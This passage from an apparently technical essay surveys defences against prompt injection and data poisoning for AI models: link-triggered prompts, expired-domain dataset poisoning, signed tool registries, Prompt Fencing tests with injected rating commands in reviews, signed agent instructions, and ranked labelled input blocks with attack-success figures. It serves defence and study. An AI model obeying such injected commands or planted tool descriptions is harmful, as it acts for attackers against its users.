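Websites have long dealt with a similar problem. Suppose Alice is logged in to her bank and visits another site with a hidden form that submits a transfer to the bank. Her browser sends the request along with the cookie that proves she is logged in, so the request looks like Alice's own instruction. In this attack, called cross-site request forgery, the browser is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, because it uses Alice's authority for someone else's purpose.

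The classic protection is a random token. The bank puts it in its own transfer form and refuses any request that arrives without it. Other sites can make Alice's browser send a request, but they can't read the bank's page to learn the token. Browsers can also withhold login cookies from requests that other sites start.

The common version of this cookie rule makes an exception when someone follows an ordinary link. Without it, people would appear logged out whenever they arrived from another site. The exception is safe as long as opening a link only displays something. An assistant that runs a prompt as soon as its link opens, as Copilot Personal did before Microsoft fixed the Reprompt vulnerability, doesn't meet that condition.

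An assistant can restore the convention by filling in the message box and waiting for Alice to press send. A token then shows that she sent the message from the assistant's own page, but not that she wrote it. This is weaker than the protection at the bank, where Alice normally fills in the form herself. Here the attacker wrote the message and Alice only submitted it, perhaps after reading the first line.

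The assistant's software therefore needs to keep a record that the text came from a link, even after the user presses send, and label the text that way for the model.

### Content that changes behind an address

Every check on an address can become outdated if the domain changes hands, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) demonstrated on datasets for training image models. Many of these datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures later. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, it expires and anyone can buy it. The new owner can then return any picture from an address that the dataset's makers once considered harmless. The study found that domains that had expired months earlier were still for sale and together controlled a modest fraction of many popular datasets.

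A web certificate doesn't help here, because the new owner controls the domain and can get a new certificate. A content hash does help, because a hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short number, and finding a second file with the same number is not feasible in practice. If the dataset's makers publish the hash of each picture, a developer can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard every picture that doesn't match.

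The hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, since anyone who can edit the page can also replace a hash posted there. A hash check also can't distinguish tampering from honest changes, so it fails when a site compresses its pictures or a newspaper corrects a spelling mistake. For pages that change often, a signature on each new version is more useful because it shows that the same publisher made the change.

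Registries of software and tools combine hashes with signatures. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for AI agents, has a central platform sign a record of each registered resource. The record includes hashes of the resource's identity document, its metadata and the complete package. A verifier accepts a correctly formatted record only after confirming that the signature comes from the trusted platform and then that it covers the current package. It has to check the hashes again each time it retrieves the resource.

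This matters for metadata because agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions. With such a registry, a developer can't get approval for a harmless description and quietly replace it afterwards. But if the registered description already contains "always use this tool first", the signature protects that sentence too, just as it would protect a hidden trigger in a registered model adapter. *AI Identity* suggests describing a model's origins with SLSA, a scale that rates how much outsiders can verify about how a piece of software was produced. A complete record of production would help investigators find poisoned data, but they could not tell from the record that the data was poisoned.

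### Known domains and rated publishers

A verified domain is useful only to a reader who knows whose it is. Lists like InjectDefuser's can supply that information. Whoever maintains the list vouches for each entry and has to update it regularly because domains change hands. Entries also have to be at the right level of the domain name, since approving all of `github.io` would approve everyone who publishes there.

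Popularity rankings measure traffic, so they are a poor guide to which sites are trustworthy. Publisher ratings assess trustworthiness more directly. NewsGuard, for example, employs journalists to assess whether news sites correct their errors and disclose who owns them. Such a rating is evidence of a publisher's habits, but it doesn't show whether a particular article is right. Raters can also disagree about the criteria, and a publisher's good record may come from before a change of owner or editor.

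Song and colleagues measured models' preferences for some sites over others, which show that models already rate sources informally. An outside rating at least has a date and stated criteria that people can examine. But it would help only a model that uses such information, and some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested barely did.

### Passing verified labels to a model

Several researchers have built systems that verify parts of a model's input before the model reads it. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, has an application wrap each part of a prompt in a "fence", a pair of tags that give its type, source, time and trust rating. The application signs the labels and content together:

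signature = Sign(private key, SHA-256(content + labels))

A gateway outside the model checks the signature on every fence and rejects the whole prompt if one is invalid. The model then reads the fences as text and is instructed never to obey anything in a fence marked as untrusted.

Peh tested this on restaurant reviews, half of which contained a false "end of review" marker followed by a command to give a rating of 100. Without fences, 141 of 150 attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 119 of 150 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attacks succeeded against either model when fences and instructions were used. The cryptography added about 2 milliseconds to requests that took around 5 seconds.

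The signatures probably contributed little to the fall from 260 successes to zero. None of those 300 attacks tried to forge a fence, so the gateway had nothing to reject. Unsigned tags with the same instructions might have worked just as well, but Peh did not test them. The signatures mattered in one separate test, where the gateway refused a prompt because a review contained a fake "trusted" fence. However, an attacker who only wants to keep a page from being summarised could trigger the same refusal by putting a broken fence in the page.

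The result also depends on the model respecting the labels, which the small model tested by Lan and colleagues did not.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signatures to the instructions that an agent writes for itself. When a user's request to analyse sales data leads to an instruction to search a file, the agent signs the new instruction and attaches a link to the original. The new instruction can never have more permissions than the old one:

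permissions(new) = permissions(original) ∩ permissions(tool) ∩ permissions(organisation)

If a web page tricks the agent into looking for passwords, the agent will sign that instruction with its own valid key. The rule on permissions will block the instruction, provided the user's request didn't cover passwords. The system also protects the agent's stored history with a chain of hashes, each calculated from the one before, so that nobody can insert or remove an entry unnoticed. Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected all attacks in their tests with no false positives. However, their theorems concern permissions, and the hash chain will preserve a false page title that enters the history as a tool's genuine output.

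*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports the most relevant measurements for false evidence. In his system, ordinary software ranks text by the channel it arrives through: the developer's instructions first, then the user, then retrieved documents, then the web. The model rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain factual statements to remove any commands. The software then puts each text in a block labelled with its rank and a random number that changes with every request. A web page's author can't know the number, so a fake label inside the page won't match.

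Shkolnikov compared this with putting everything into one unlabelled prompt, using the open model Gemma 4 26B:

| Outcome | Single prompt | Ranked and labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted injected commands | 27% | 94% |
| Followed the higher-ranked source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Resisted planted false facts | 67% | 82% |
| Credited a fact from the web to the web | 0% | 92% |
| Did ordinary tasks well | 77% | 73% |

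Resistance to commands fell to 87% when attackers adapted to the system. A separate program decides which actions the model may take, and no attack got past it.

The second and fourth rows show that a model can use verified labels to do more than ignore commands. In one example, the model reported that guided tours of the Sydney Opera House were available "according to a web source", because the more trusted document did not mention them. The 0% is not a fair baseline, since a model without labels has no way to credit the right source. The improvement on planted facts could be due to chance, because it comes from few cases. Because all web pages have the same rank, the labels would not help the model choose between a regulator's notice and an imitation on `pages.test`.

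A developer could add finer labels from the checks described above, such as the registrable domain, the organisation matched to that domain in a maintained list, and whether an email passed DMARC. None of these three studies tested that combination.

### Honest sources without credentials, deceivers with them

Labels like these could lead a model to distrust everyone who lacks them. An assistant that treated email as suspicious whenever the sender's domain had no enforcing DMARC policy would suspect email from about 63% of the leading domains in Chenard's sample. Young and colleagues similarly worry that people will dismiss authentic pictures for lacking credentials, and they call for research into how to display the difference.

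A missing credential can be weak evidence against a source. Suppose 37% of honest domains enforce DMARC and 20% of dishonest ones do (the 20% is invented for illustration). Starting from even odds, a domain that enforces DMARC is 65% likely to be honest and one that doesn't is 44% likely, which is little reason to reject its mail. A missing credential is much stronger evidence when the source normally has one. If a bank has publicly asked receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC, a failing message in its name deserves real suspicion.

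Many deceptive sources would also pass every check. Site operators themselves wrote most of the injected commands that Khodayari and colleagues found. Real companies, such as those behind the "Summarize with AI" prompts, can have valid certificates, authenticated email and signed pages.

Verification can still make deception riskier, because it ties each false statement to an identity that can lose its reputation. How much riskier depends on how easily the deceiver can get another identity. A new domain is cheap, but extended validation would require a new legal identity, which is harder to get. That requirement would also shut out honest people who publish anonymously or can't afford the paperwork.
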